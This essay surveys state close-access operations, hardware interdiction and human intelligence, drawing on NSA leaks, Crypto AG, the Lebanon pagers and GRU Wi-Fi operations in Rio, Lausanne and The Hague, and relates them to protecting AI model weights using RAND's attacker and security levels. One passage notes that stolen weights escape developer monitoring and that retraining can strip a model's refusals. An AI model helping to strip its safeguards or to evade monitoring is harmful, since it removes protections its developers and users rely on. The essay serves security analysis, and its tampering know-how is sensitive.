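# Close-access operations, hardware interdiction and human intelligence: state capabilities that incident data rarely show, and their weight in AI security

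## What close-access operations, hardware interdiction and human intelligence are

Close-access operations, hardware interdiction and human intelligence are ways for a state to obtain information that it cannot easily reach by hacking over the internet. In a close-access operation, the attacker places a person or device at or near the target, for example in a car within range of its Wi-Fi. In hardware interdiction, an intelligence service intercepts equipment on its way to a buyer, alters it and sends it on. Human intelligence, or HUMINT, means obtaining information or access through people, whom a service may recruit, coerce or place. Remote access, the usual alternative, means entering a system over a network, with no person or altered object near the target.

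In 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi. The Dutch authorities caught and expelled them. Statistics on remote hacking would not have included the attempt, because the officers had to be physically close to the building.

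### Where the lines run

A 2009 report on cyberattack from the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, distinguished remote access from close access. Its editors, Owens, Dam and Lin, reasoned that any attack on a computer needs a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload, which is whatever the attacker does once inside. Spying and sabotage differ only in the payload. An attacker with remote access works from a distance, typically across the internet, while close access relies on hardware or software that covert agents, vendors or others install locally. The editors added that close access can happen anywhere in a system's supply chain, so by their definition interdiction is a kind of close access.

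They also classed attacks over a wireless network as remote access. That seems the wrong category for a defender, because a Wi-Fi signal fades over a short distance. Somebody has to carry the equipment into range and risks being caught there, as the officers in The Hague were. Interdiction, by contrast, deserves its own name because an intelligence service that alters a router in a warehouse never needs to go near the buyer. Interdiction and many close-access operations both use implants, which are hardware or software hidden in a device to give an attacker later access.

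Human intelligence overlaps with what security staff call the insider threat. An employee who steals files out of a grudge is an insider, but the theft is a human intelligence operation only if a foreign service is behind it. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) separates insiders whom someone compromises from those who were untrustworthy in the first place, and notes that a phishing email can trick an honest employee into giving away secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, lists specific methods within the human route, including bribery, extortion, seduction, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation) and candidate placement (preparing one's own agent to win a job at the target).

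The routes combine, and remote access is often the last step:

- A recruited employee plugs an implant into an office computer, and operators abroad use it from then on.
- A service intercepts a network switch, hides an implant in it and waits for the buyer to install it behind his own defences.
- A team in a parked car captures a Wi-Fi password, and colleagues at home later try it on the organisation's other systems.

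The 2007 committee warned that insiders may also introduce hostile modifications into equipment at any point between the factory and the end user.

The best reason to use these methods is the air gap, the practice of keeping a sensitive system off every outside network. According to a leaked entry on air-gapped networks in Intellipedia, the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, an attacker must implant devices by direct physical attack, through a trusted insider (possibly an unwitting one), or by attacking the supply chain. The entry does not list ordinary remote hacking as an option. Interdiction is one form of supply chain attack.

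### Costs and risks compared

The National Research Council committee judged that remote attacks are generally much less expensive, less risky and easier to conduct than tampering with hardware or compromising an insider. This is mostly because a hostile party 10,000 miles away can attack an internet-connected computer in the United States as easily as someone next door, and national borders make prosecution or retaliation difficult. The committee's judgement covers expense, risk and ease, while the table's entries on staff, scale and traces are inferences from how each route works.

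| | Remote hacking | Close-access operation | Hardware interdiction | Human intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per extra target | Low once the tools exist | Travel, equipment and planning for each site | Handling and alteration of each item | Long work by an officer on each recruit |
| Staff | Operators at desks, several victims each | A field team with technical support | People with a hold on the delivery route, and a workshop | Officers who find, approach and run each source |
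| Risk of arrest | Low while operators stay at home | High on foreign soil | Low if the item passes through friendly territory | Falls on the officer and above all on the recruit |
| Ability to scale | Thousands of victims | One site at a time | As many items as the workshop can handle | One person at a time |
| Traces left | Logs, malicious code, network traffic | Witnesses, camera footage, perhaps a device | An altered object in the victim's hands | Meetings, payments, a person who may confess |

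Remote hacking differs most from close-access operations in scale. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing AI models, describes the SolarWinds operation. Beginning in 2019, a group that probably worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the update mechanism of SolarWinds, a software company, and 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor. The group then chose more than 200 of them to target further and kept its access for about 14 months. A human operator ran each of these intrusions. Remote hacking therefore also takes staff when the attacker cares about a particular victim, though the staff don't have to travel.

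Prices per target can mislead, because a state has already paid for most of what it uses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) pointed out that such attackers build capabilities once and reuse them, so another operation costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. The devices themselves can be cheap. Nevo mentioned a USB cable, sold openly for $180, with a hidden device inside that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, though he had seen no report of anyone using it in an attack. The money in a close-access operation presumably goes to the people who get such a device into the building.

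The risk of arrest depends a good deal on which country the operation takes place in. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state trying to steal in secret, but its researchers warned that protection will be significantly harder for companies whose own country's services have a history of operating on home soil. In those countries, an intelligence officer who opens a parcel or enters an office has little to fear from the police.

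Remote hacking is better on most of these counts, and an attacker who would accept any of a thousand victims has little reason to try anything else. Other methods become more attractive when the attacker needs one particular target and its owner has disconnected it from the network.

### Model weights as a target

Model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, could become a target of that kind. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024 RAND cited training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Nevo said that the costs were still rising rapidly. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would still need computer chips, some skill in machine learning and the model's architecture, the structure into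 which the weights fit, but RAND's researchers thought that the thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

He would also escape the developer's control. Companies monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests, but monitoring stops at the company's own servers, and further training can remove the refusals.

A state might want the weights to compete or to do harm, and its aim affects how long they stay valuable. Nevo thought a stolen model might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, although newer models would overtake it. If an attacker wants a model because it can help with something terrible, it remains just as useful when a better one arrives a few months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how developers use to improve their models. Weights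 give a thief a working system at once, while an insight may be useful through several generations of models if the thief has the computing power and engineers to apply it.

Some insights can be leaked in a short conversation, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. RAND's researchers expected that size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. To steal the weights, a recruit inside the company would have to move a very large file or help someone else move it.

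The recorded leaks of model weights provide little evidence about state capabilities. By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both, someone who already had access put the weights online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer.

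### Attackers and protection on one scale

How much protection AI model weights need depends on who tries to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the effort behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
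| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access in its place |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
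| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough thresholds along a continuum. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

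The definitions of the attacker classes first include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations at OC4, alongside hackers, so the three routes are a normal part of state work at that level. Less capable attackers can also use them, and the OC3 definition already includes insiders. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of algorithmic insights, the participants rated human intelligence as highly feasible for all five classes. Hardware supply chain compromise looked much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence in the field.

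Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection that should stop operations in the class of the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 operations. RAND wrote that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states. It was more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those states' top-priority operations.

Their caution reflects how little evidence there is about the most capable attackers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year and understand them well. They know less about OC3, and there is "huge uncertainty" about the classes above it. Some experts his team consulted thought standard industry practice already protects a company against the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo rejected both views, though the range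 between them is very wide. He argued that known breaches contradict the first, and that states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted, which contradicts the second.

RAND's interviewees gave widely varied answers about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, but similar ones about ordinary digital attacks. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They are in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check the claim, which comes without a count of the attacks or a list of the methods.

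A company that plans its defences from recorded cases will therefore learn a lot about criminals but very little about an attacker who would use a parked car, a parcel or a recruit. Everyone agrees that states have these capabilities, but almost nobody records their use. States may hardly ever use them against companies, or they may use them without the victims finding out. The lack of recorded cases fits both explanations equally well, so a defender cannot tell from it which is true.

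## How intelligence services intercept and modify equipment in transit

Hardware interdiction has left better public evidence than most secret methods because someone who worked on it explained it in writing. In June 2010, a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, described the process to colleagues in *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, an article on the agency's internal news site. SIGINT is signals intelligence, the agency's main business. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it with his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*.

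### The NSA's process, step by step

The manager belonged to Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit. The process had six steps:

1. The agency selects a shipment of network equipment, such as servers or routers, that is on its way to a target.
2. It diverts the shipment to a secret location.
3. TAO staff there install beacon implants in the devices, with support from the unit's remote operators. A beacon is an implant that contacts its owner's servers to announce that it is running.
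4. The staff repack the devices.
5. They send the package on to its original destination.
6. The agency waits for the buyer to install the equipment and for the beacon to call back.

Two photographs accompany the text. In one, staff carefully open intercepted packages. The other is of a "load station", where the beacon goes in.

The manager covered all this in a few sentences and left out what are probably the hardest parts. The agency must learn that a target has placed an order, what the order contains and how it will travel. It must then get the goods from the carrier and return them before the delay looks odd. The manager credited "Intelligence Community partners" with helping, but named neither them nor the carriers.

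The article describes one case in which the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company, ordered equipment for its internet backbone, the main lines that carry a country's traffic. The NSA knew what the order was for and loaded the devices with beacons. Several months later, one of them called back. Operators then surveyed the surrounding network and discovered that Syria's mobile phone traffic ran over the same backbone. The agency had never broken into that mobile network before, but it could now automatically collect call records, including who called whom and where the subscribers were. The same access led to call records from other mobile networks in the region and to a telephone switch that supplied the content of calls.

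The NSA manager called such operations "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they put access points into hard networks in advance. The manager headed a team in the unit and was writing for colleagues, gave no count of shipments, beacons or failures, and presumably chose the Syrian case as a favourite example. Another leaked document offers some support for the claim. *Everybody Does It*, a 2019 Intercept article about what the Snowden files contain on supply chains, cites a 2007 presentation that credits TAO's covert hacking with some of the most significant successes of US spy agencies. The presentation covers hacking over a network and by physical interdiction together, so it doesn't show how much interdiction contributed. According to the presentation, the NSA used supply chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks". Interdiction can be rare and still very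 productive if the agency saves it for networks it can't enter any other way.

The Intercept found a second successful case on a slide from a 2013 NSA programme review. The target was a network for classified telephone calls over the internet. At an "overseas location", the NSA intercepted an order of equipment for the network from a manufacturer in China and added beacons. The presenters reported that they had learned in detail how the target bought its hardware, and expected to use this knowledge again. The first step of the process therefore gets easier with practice, as long as the target keeps buying the same way.

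### What the staff installed

The 2010 article mentions beacons without describing any, but leaked pages of an internal catalogue are more specific. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages, dated 2008 and 2009, on which a group called ANT offered tools to TAO's hackers. The magazine didn't identify its source, who may not have been Snowden. Each page of NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) briefly describes one product and gives its code name, price and status.

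At least six of the pages list interdiction as a way to deliver the product. For two of these products, IRONCHEF and GINSU, it is the only delivery method listed, and both depend on an added piece of hardware.

The NSA's IRONCHEF targeted a model of HP ProLiant server. After intercepting a server, staff installed a software implant for spying and a hardware implant with a two-way radio. IRONCHEF itself hid in the BIOS, which runs before the operating system loads. If the software implant disappeared, NSA operators could use IRONCHEF to get back into the machine from a listening post, find out why, and install it again. Reinstalling the operating system would not have removed IRONCHEF or the hardware implant.

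GINSU worked similarly in desktop computers. Staff put a hardware implant called BULLDOZER into an expansion slot of the intercepted machine. If an operating system upgrade or reinstallation later removed the spying software, GINSU could restore it at the next restart. The catalogue lists GINSU as released and deployed, so the NSA had apparently used it by 2008. It lists IRONCHEF only as "ready for immediate delivery".

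The products on the other four pages can be installed through either remote access or interdiction. One of them, DEITYBOUNCE, altered the BIOS of certain Dell servers. According to the catalogue, a "non-technical operator" could install it by interdiction, using a USB stick. The person who handles the parcel therefore doesn't need to be an engineer, which widens the choice of people and places for the work.

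Many catalogue products didn't depend on intercepting shipments. NSA operators could transfer HEADWATER, a back door for routers made by the Chinese company Huawei, over the internet. They could also install JETPLOW remotely on Cisco firewalls if another NSA implant was already there, and the catalogue describes JETPLOW as widely deployed. The NSA evidently didn't interdict equipment when it could gain access remotely. The hardware was cheap. A miniature radio transceiver that gave an implant its wireless link cost $750 to $1,000, depending on the size of the order.

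The catalogue pages are old, and Der Spiegel thought the set was far from complete. The magazine found no sign in the documents that manufacturers were complicit, according to Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*. Several manufacturers said that they did not work with governments to modify their products. The process did not require their knowledge, since it starts after the goods leave the factory. The NSA declined to answer questions about specific operations, and its statement about TAO's work did not dispute the catalogue.

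### Field staff and overseas sites

Handling a package in transit requires people in the right country, and the NSA funds and directs a programme called Target Exploitation (TAREX) that supplies them. In October 2014 The Intercept published the NSA's *Target Exploitation Classification Guide* (2012), which sets out how secret each fact about the programme is. TAREX carries out clandestine close-access operations around the world, along with human intelligence work under the authority of the US Army.

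In the guide, the NSA (2012) classified as secret the fact that TAREX performs "physical subversion", which covers close access, work in a target's supply chain and hardware implants. The NSA's *Classification Guide for Computer Network Exploitation* (2015) has almost the same list for the agency's hacking operations generally, which suggests that interdiction was by then an established category of work with its own secrecy rules.

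According to the TAREX guide, the programme had staff at NSA centres in Hawaii, Texas and Georgia. Abroad, it had a presence in Germany, South Korea and Beijing, and undercover staff at US embassies. Some TAREX staff were part of human intelligence operations at the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department. *Core Secrets*, the article published with the guide, notes that China, South Korea and Germany all have large manufacturers of telecommunications equipment (Maass and Poitras, 2014).

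The guide doesn't establish that the staff in those countries were tampering with equipment as it left the factories. As Maass and Poitras noted, it doesn't describe what the staff abroad did or how extensive their operations were. A classification guide proves that the agency had an activity worth classifying, but not how often it happened. A 2011 presentation on the Special Collection Service, which the NSA and CIA run together from US diplomatic buildings, adds slightly more. It describes 80 sites worldwide and the supply chain "opportunities" that arise there.

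### Owning the manufacturer

An intelligence service that owns the manufacturer does not need to intercept equipment, because it leaves the factory already altered. The clearest example is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. A Washington Post investigation, republished in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, drew on internal histories of the operation by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

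In 1951 Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, agreed over dinner with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker models to the rest. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In June 1970 the CIA and BND secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies.

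The alteration was mathematical. Encryption machines of this type scramble a message using a long stream of characters that is supposed to look random. The NSA's design appeared to produce an endless stream but repeated itself often enough for the agency's experts and computers to find the pattern. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weak ones for everyone else. Unlike a beacon, a weakened machine sends no signal back to the agencies, so they still had to intercept the encrypted messages separately, but breaking them could take seconds where it might otherwise have taken months.

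Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries. According to the internal histories, its machines at times accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. People who ran or admired the operation wrote these histories, so the figures may be too high, but Swiss documents confirm the central facts. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak devices. In its formal reply, *Stellungnahme* (2021), the Swiss government described the company as having passed into joint American and German ownership in the 1970s.

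Swiss intelligence then collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too. The weakness had been built for two other services, which shows that whoever plants one cannot be sure that others won't use it.

The Soviet Union and China, the two countries whose messages the United States most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto because they suspected its links to the West. Owning a supplier gives access only to customers who trust it. The operation therefore did not cover these two countries, although the CIA learned something about them from other governments' messages.

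### Selling through front companies

A service can also set up a small company to sell altered goods to one customer. The Intercept found several European examples in Intellipedia entries. According to one entry, the BND had set up a few front companies by 2005 to gain supply chain access to unidentified computer components. American officials learned this from an official exchange with a foreign service. Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German author who studies the BND, told The Intercept that typically one full-time employee founds a small company to run a single operation.

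The same entry describes how, from 2002, France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services, and by 2004 could read everything on them. The Americans got this information from one cooperative source with indirect access, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's account of its own work in Syria.

In September 2024 Israel killed dozens of people and injured thousands, including civilians, with altered pagers and hand-held radios in Lebanon. Thousands of pagers exploded on 17 September, and the radios exploded the next day. Members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, carried many of the devices. The pagers bore the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, whose founder told reporters that a Budapest firm called BAC Consulting had made them under licence. Intelligence officials told journalists that BAC was an Israeli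 front. In November Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, but despite this caution it took delivery of thousands of altered devices. An attacker who controls the seller can take as long as he likes to build and test the product, whereas NSA staff at a load station had to finish before a package's delay became suspicious.

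### Trackers in AI chip shipments

The most recent public example involves AI hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In August 2025 Reuters reported, in an article that The Nation Thailand ran as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments to find smugglers. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic. Five others in the AI server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, whose servers contain Nvidia and AMD chips.

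The trackers were usually in the packaging, but two people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

Reuters couldn't establish how often the authorities did this, when they started or where on the route they added the trackers. Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to place trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices, which doesn't rule out that someone else did. Super Micro declined to discuss the matter, and AMD didn't respond. The account therefore depends on unnamed sources, though there are several and they work in different parts of the trade.

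US law enforcement has used trackers for decades on other export-restricted goods, such as aeroplane parts. Trackers are a modest form of tampering, because they report where a box is without giving anyone access to the computer. But anyone who can place a tracker inside a server has had the server open, and that is most of what interdiction requires. The smugglers also found some of the devices, so a recipient who expects tampering and looks for it can sometimes find it.

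### The Supermicro dispute

China's services presumably have similar ambitions, but the best-known accusation against them is still unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added, during manufacture in China, to motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro. The chips allegedly gave Chinese spies access to servers at more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, six of them current or former senior national security officials.

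The companies' denials were unusually direct. Apple said there was "no truth" to the claim that it had found malicious chips in its servers, and Amazon said the report's inaccuracies about Amazon were so numerous that they were hard to count. Supermicro said that no customer had ever told it of such chips and that an outside audit had found none. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Two of Bloomberg's named sources also questioned its conclusions.

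Bloomberg stood by the story and later reported that a large American telecommunications company had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted in the original story, was sceptical of that claim too.

The Snowden files that The Intercept reviewed date from 2007 to 2013, so they have no direct bearing on Bloomberg's allegations, but they do contain relevant American assessments of China. A 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that China was "probably" conducting supply chain operations. The agencies admitted considerable uncertainty, partly because they lacked the technology to detect tampering reliably. A later Intellipedia entry appears to refer to malicious BIOS software from the Chinese military, although its wording is ambiguous.

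None of this corroborates the Supermicro story. Bloomberg had many sources, but an altered board that outside experts could examine would be stronger evidence than any number of sources, and no such board has settled the dispute. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and the two governments said only that they had no reason to doubt the companies. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told The Intercept that the attack would have worked as described but that the story was false. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the story was plausible but lacked enough evidence.

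Galperin also argued that altering a design or a production line is very risky for the attacker, and that less risky alternatives exist. Altered boards may reach many customers, any of whom could discover the chip, while an interdicted package goes to only one. If China's services wanted access to a particular company, they would have had good reason to intercept a delivery instead, as the NSA did in the Syrian case.

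### Where interdiction fails

Each of the six steps gives the buyer some chance to stop the operation. The first is the easiest to disrupt, because interdiction depends on knowing which package is going to the target. An intelligence service will struggle to identify the right package if the buyer takes equipment from a shop's existing stock or orders through a company with no visible connection to the buyer. The NSA's satisfaction at learning how its telephone target bought hardware also suggests that this knowledge matters. Large buyers find it hard to hide their purchases, because an organisation that orders thousands of specialised servers can't pass for someone else and may have only a few possible suppliers. Changing suppliers at random also carries a risk, since one of them could be a front company.

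Collecting equipment from the factory, or sending staff to travel with it, would remove the chance to divert it. But this protects equipment only in transit, so it would not have helped Crypto's customers, and it would not help a buyer whose supplier had accepted altered components before shipping.

Inspection on arrival works best against crude additions. The resellers who removed trackers were probably looking for them, and a smartphone-sized object inside a server is conspicuous. The transceivers in the ANT catalogue were far smaller, one about 16 millimetres on each side. FitzPatrick told The Intercept that a modern server has hundreds of active components, dozens with their own firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. In his view, only destructive testing against a known good example could truly show that a server was clean, and defining a good example is nearly impossible.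 A buyer can take apart a sample of a large order, but the sample has a good chance of missing a single altered machine.

To counter modified firmware, a buyer can compare a server's firmware with the manufacturer's copy or replace it on arrival. Some processors also will not start a computer whose firmware lacks the manufacturer's approval. Weaver cited Intel's Boot Guard and Apple's iPhone as designs that already work this way, and wanted the US government to require such designs in the computers it buys. Manufacturers of BIOS software told The Intercept that their newer products had protections that those in the leaked documents lacked. These measures would probably stop some of the tools in the 2008 catalogue, though under Weaver's rule the buyer would still have to trust the processor itself.

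Old implants could also fail without anyone looking for them. DEITYBOUNCE worked only with particular BIOS versions. Another catalogue product, FEEDTROUGH, had to recognise the firewall's operating system, and if it didn't, the firewall started normally. An update at the right moment could therefore stop an implant from working by accident. The NSA's engineers had planned for this too, and HALLUXWATER, a back door for Huawei firewalls, could survive upgrades of both the operating system and the firmware that starts the device. Updating a device on delivery is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that the device is clean.

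Even if the NSA makes no mistakes, a beacon may never contact it. The buyer may leave the equipment in a storeroom, install it in a less interesting network than expected, or keep it off the internet. A firewall that allows a new device to contact only approved addresses would block an ordinary beacon and might reveal it in the logs. The manager in 2010 did not mention any beacons that failed to make contact. In the Syrian case, the agency waited several months, and during that time it couldn't have known whether the operation had failed or was just slow.

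For equipment on isolated networks, the catalogue listed implants that communicate by radio. An implant like the one that accompanied IRONCHEF can send data without using the owner's network, so the traffic doesn't pass through a firewall. A small transmitter hidden in a computer has a short range, however, so somebody has to place a receiver nearby. An interdiction operation against an isolated network may therefore require a person or device near the building, with the same risk of discovery that the officers in The Hague faced.

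## How operators break into networks and buildings from close range

The officers who parked beside the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague had done similar work elsewhere. Two of them belonged to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and much of what the public knows about their travels comes from an American criminal case. In October 2018 US prosecutors announced charges against seven GRU officers in *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in its announcement, *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, that the charges were accusations and the defendants were presumed innocent. They live in Russia, so a trial is unlikely. The prosecutors had physical evidence from equipment the Dutch had seized from the team,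 and logs or forensic data from two of the hacked organisations.

### Teams that travelled when remote hacking fell short

According to the indictment, the unit often worked from Russia. Its officers researched an organisation and its staff, registered lookalike web addresses, and sent emails linking to fake login pages. For Westinghouse, an American nuclear power company, they used an address with a "q" in place of the "g". If the emails captured no passwords, or only passwords for accounts without the access they needed, a team of officers flew to the target's location. The team broke into Wi-Fi networks that the target's staff used, often in hotels. Colleagues in Russia supported the team and took over the access once it was gained.

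The unit had several targets in 2016, and three of the charged officers also face a separate American indictment over hacking connected with that year's presidential election. But all the trips abroad that prosecutors describe for 2016 targeted anti-doping officials. An investigator for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had described a state-run doping programme in Russia, and 111 Russian athletes missed the Rio de Janeiro Olympics as a result. Prosecutors allege that the GRU stole athletes' medical records and published some of them, sometimes after altering them, under the name of an invented activist group.

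Aleksei Morenets, one of the unit's travelling hackers, went to Rio from 10 to 19 July 2016 and returned with Evgenii Serebriakov from 13 to 19 August, during the Games. While they were there, a colleague researched a hotel chain that housed Olympic and anti-doping officials, and within minutes was researching the Wi-Fi routers that some of its hotels used. About 15 hours before the two men left, an International Olympic Committee anti-doping official logged into WADA's database from a Brazilian internet address. The GRU captured the password and used it to copy the records that the official could open, but did not get into the rest of the database.

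The indictment puts the officers, the research on routers and the stolen password in the same week, but does not explain how they took the password. The evidence linking the team to a second theft in Rio is weaker still. On 6 September the GRU got into the email account of a senior official of the US Anti-Doping Agency, who was in the city and had been using hotel Wi-Fi. The mailbox held more than 90,000 messages. The hackers then tried the official's password on 33 other systems at the agency, without success. Morenets and Serebriakov had left 18 days before the break-in. Prosecutors describe the trips as an attempt to gain lasting access to Wi-Fi networks, so the men may have left a way in, but the password could also have leaked by some other route.

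The dates also don't quite fit the claim that teams travelled because remote hacking had failed. The earliest remote activity against WADA that the indictment lists is a network scan on 18 July, the day before Morenets's first trip ended. The first phishing emails went out on 4 August, and about four WADA employees gave up their passwords. The August trip followed a remote campaign that had partly worked, and the U.S. Department of Justice called it only "likely" that the team travelled to get access it still lacked. The July trip looks more like preparation. The GRU could have known long in advance that the officials it cared about would gather in Rio, and it had reason to study their networks before they arrived.

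The operation in Lausanne, Switzerland, that September was a clearer success. According to the indictment, Serebriakov checked in on 18 September at the hotel where WADA was holding a conference, and Morenets took a room in a hotel nearby. The next day they broke into the conference hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to get into the laptop of a senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport. Other GRU hackers used the official's password to enter the centre's network in Canada and kept their access until at least 24 October, when the centre took the network offline.

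They almost gave themselves away on the second day, when the official found an email in the laptop's sent folder that he or she had never written. It was addressed to another sporting body's chief medical officer, was full of typing errors, and had an imitation mobile phone signature that read "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". The hackers still stayed in the Canadian network for another month. By the time the centre shut them out, the two travellers were long gone. A few nights in a hotel had been enough for the travellers to open a network on another continent. Even perfect security at the centre's offices in Ottawa would not have stopped them, because they attacked an employee on a business trip.

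### The Hague, April 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in England. Morenets and Serebriakov flew to the Netherlands on 10 April with two other GRU officers, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin. All four had diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy official took them through customs. The passports had almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018).

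The team stayed next to the OPCW's headquarters. On 11 April Sotnikov and Minin hired a Citroën and hid the hacking equipment in its boot. Two days later the team parked outside the Marriott Hotel, beside the OPCW, with the boot facing the headquarters and the antenna covered by a jacket. The equipment could intercept Wi-Fi signals from a distance and collect login details. The team could control it from a laptop or over a mobile connection, so nobody had to sit next to it.

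At about half past four, after the team had switched the equipment on, the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) intervened. Morenets tried to destroy a phone. The service's director, Onno Eichelsheim, said the men had not breached the OPCW's security. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an analysis on the blog Electrospaces, says the Dutch escorted the four men to a plane to Moscow without even formally expelling them. It adds that countries usually send foreign spies home, partly because they want the same treatment for their own. *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy* (Uren, 2025), a security newsletter, incorrectly says the Dutch arrested the men.

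The equipment the men abandoned held traces of earlier GRU operations. Some of it had connected to Wi-Fi at both Lausanne hotels and at a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, and it contained a picture that placed Serebriakov at the Rio Olympics. Morenets had a taxi receipt for a journey from a street behind the unit's headquarters to a Moscow airport. The four also had train tickets to Bern for 17 April, and Serebriakov had searched online for the laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, which had analysed the nerve agent from the Skripal case. Prosecutors concluded that the laboratory was the next target.

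How the laptop was used in Malaysia is less certain. After the MIVD's press conference, DutchNews reported that the laptop had apparently given the GRU access to Malaysian police and judicial authorities, who were investigating the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The American prosecutors mentioned only the laptop's connection to hotel Wi-Fi.

An operation like this is cheap compared with what a state can spend. Serebriakov's backpack contained a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device that imitates a legitimate wireless network and costs about $100, according to the Electrospaces analysis. The equipment in the car was presumably much more expensive, and the team carried €20,000 and $20,000 in cash. Four people, a hired car and some hotel rooms would still probably fit within RAND's OC3 class, which allows ten people and $1 million. A criminal gang would lack the diplomatic passports, the embassy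 official at the airport and the near-certainty of being allowed to fly home.

That near-certainty may explain the carelessness. The Electrospaces analysis argued that officers in a hostile country would have carried nothing that could identify them, and that the GRU evidently didn't expect much trouble in the Netherlands. Russia's foreign ministry said that the men were technical experts who had come to test the cyber security of Russian diplomatic missions. The receipt, the cash and the antenna made this hard to believe. The failure brought Moscow bad publicity, since the Dutch released photographs and the Americans published names. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the GRU sent phishing emails to the OPCW a month after the failed operation.

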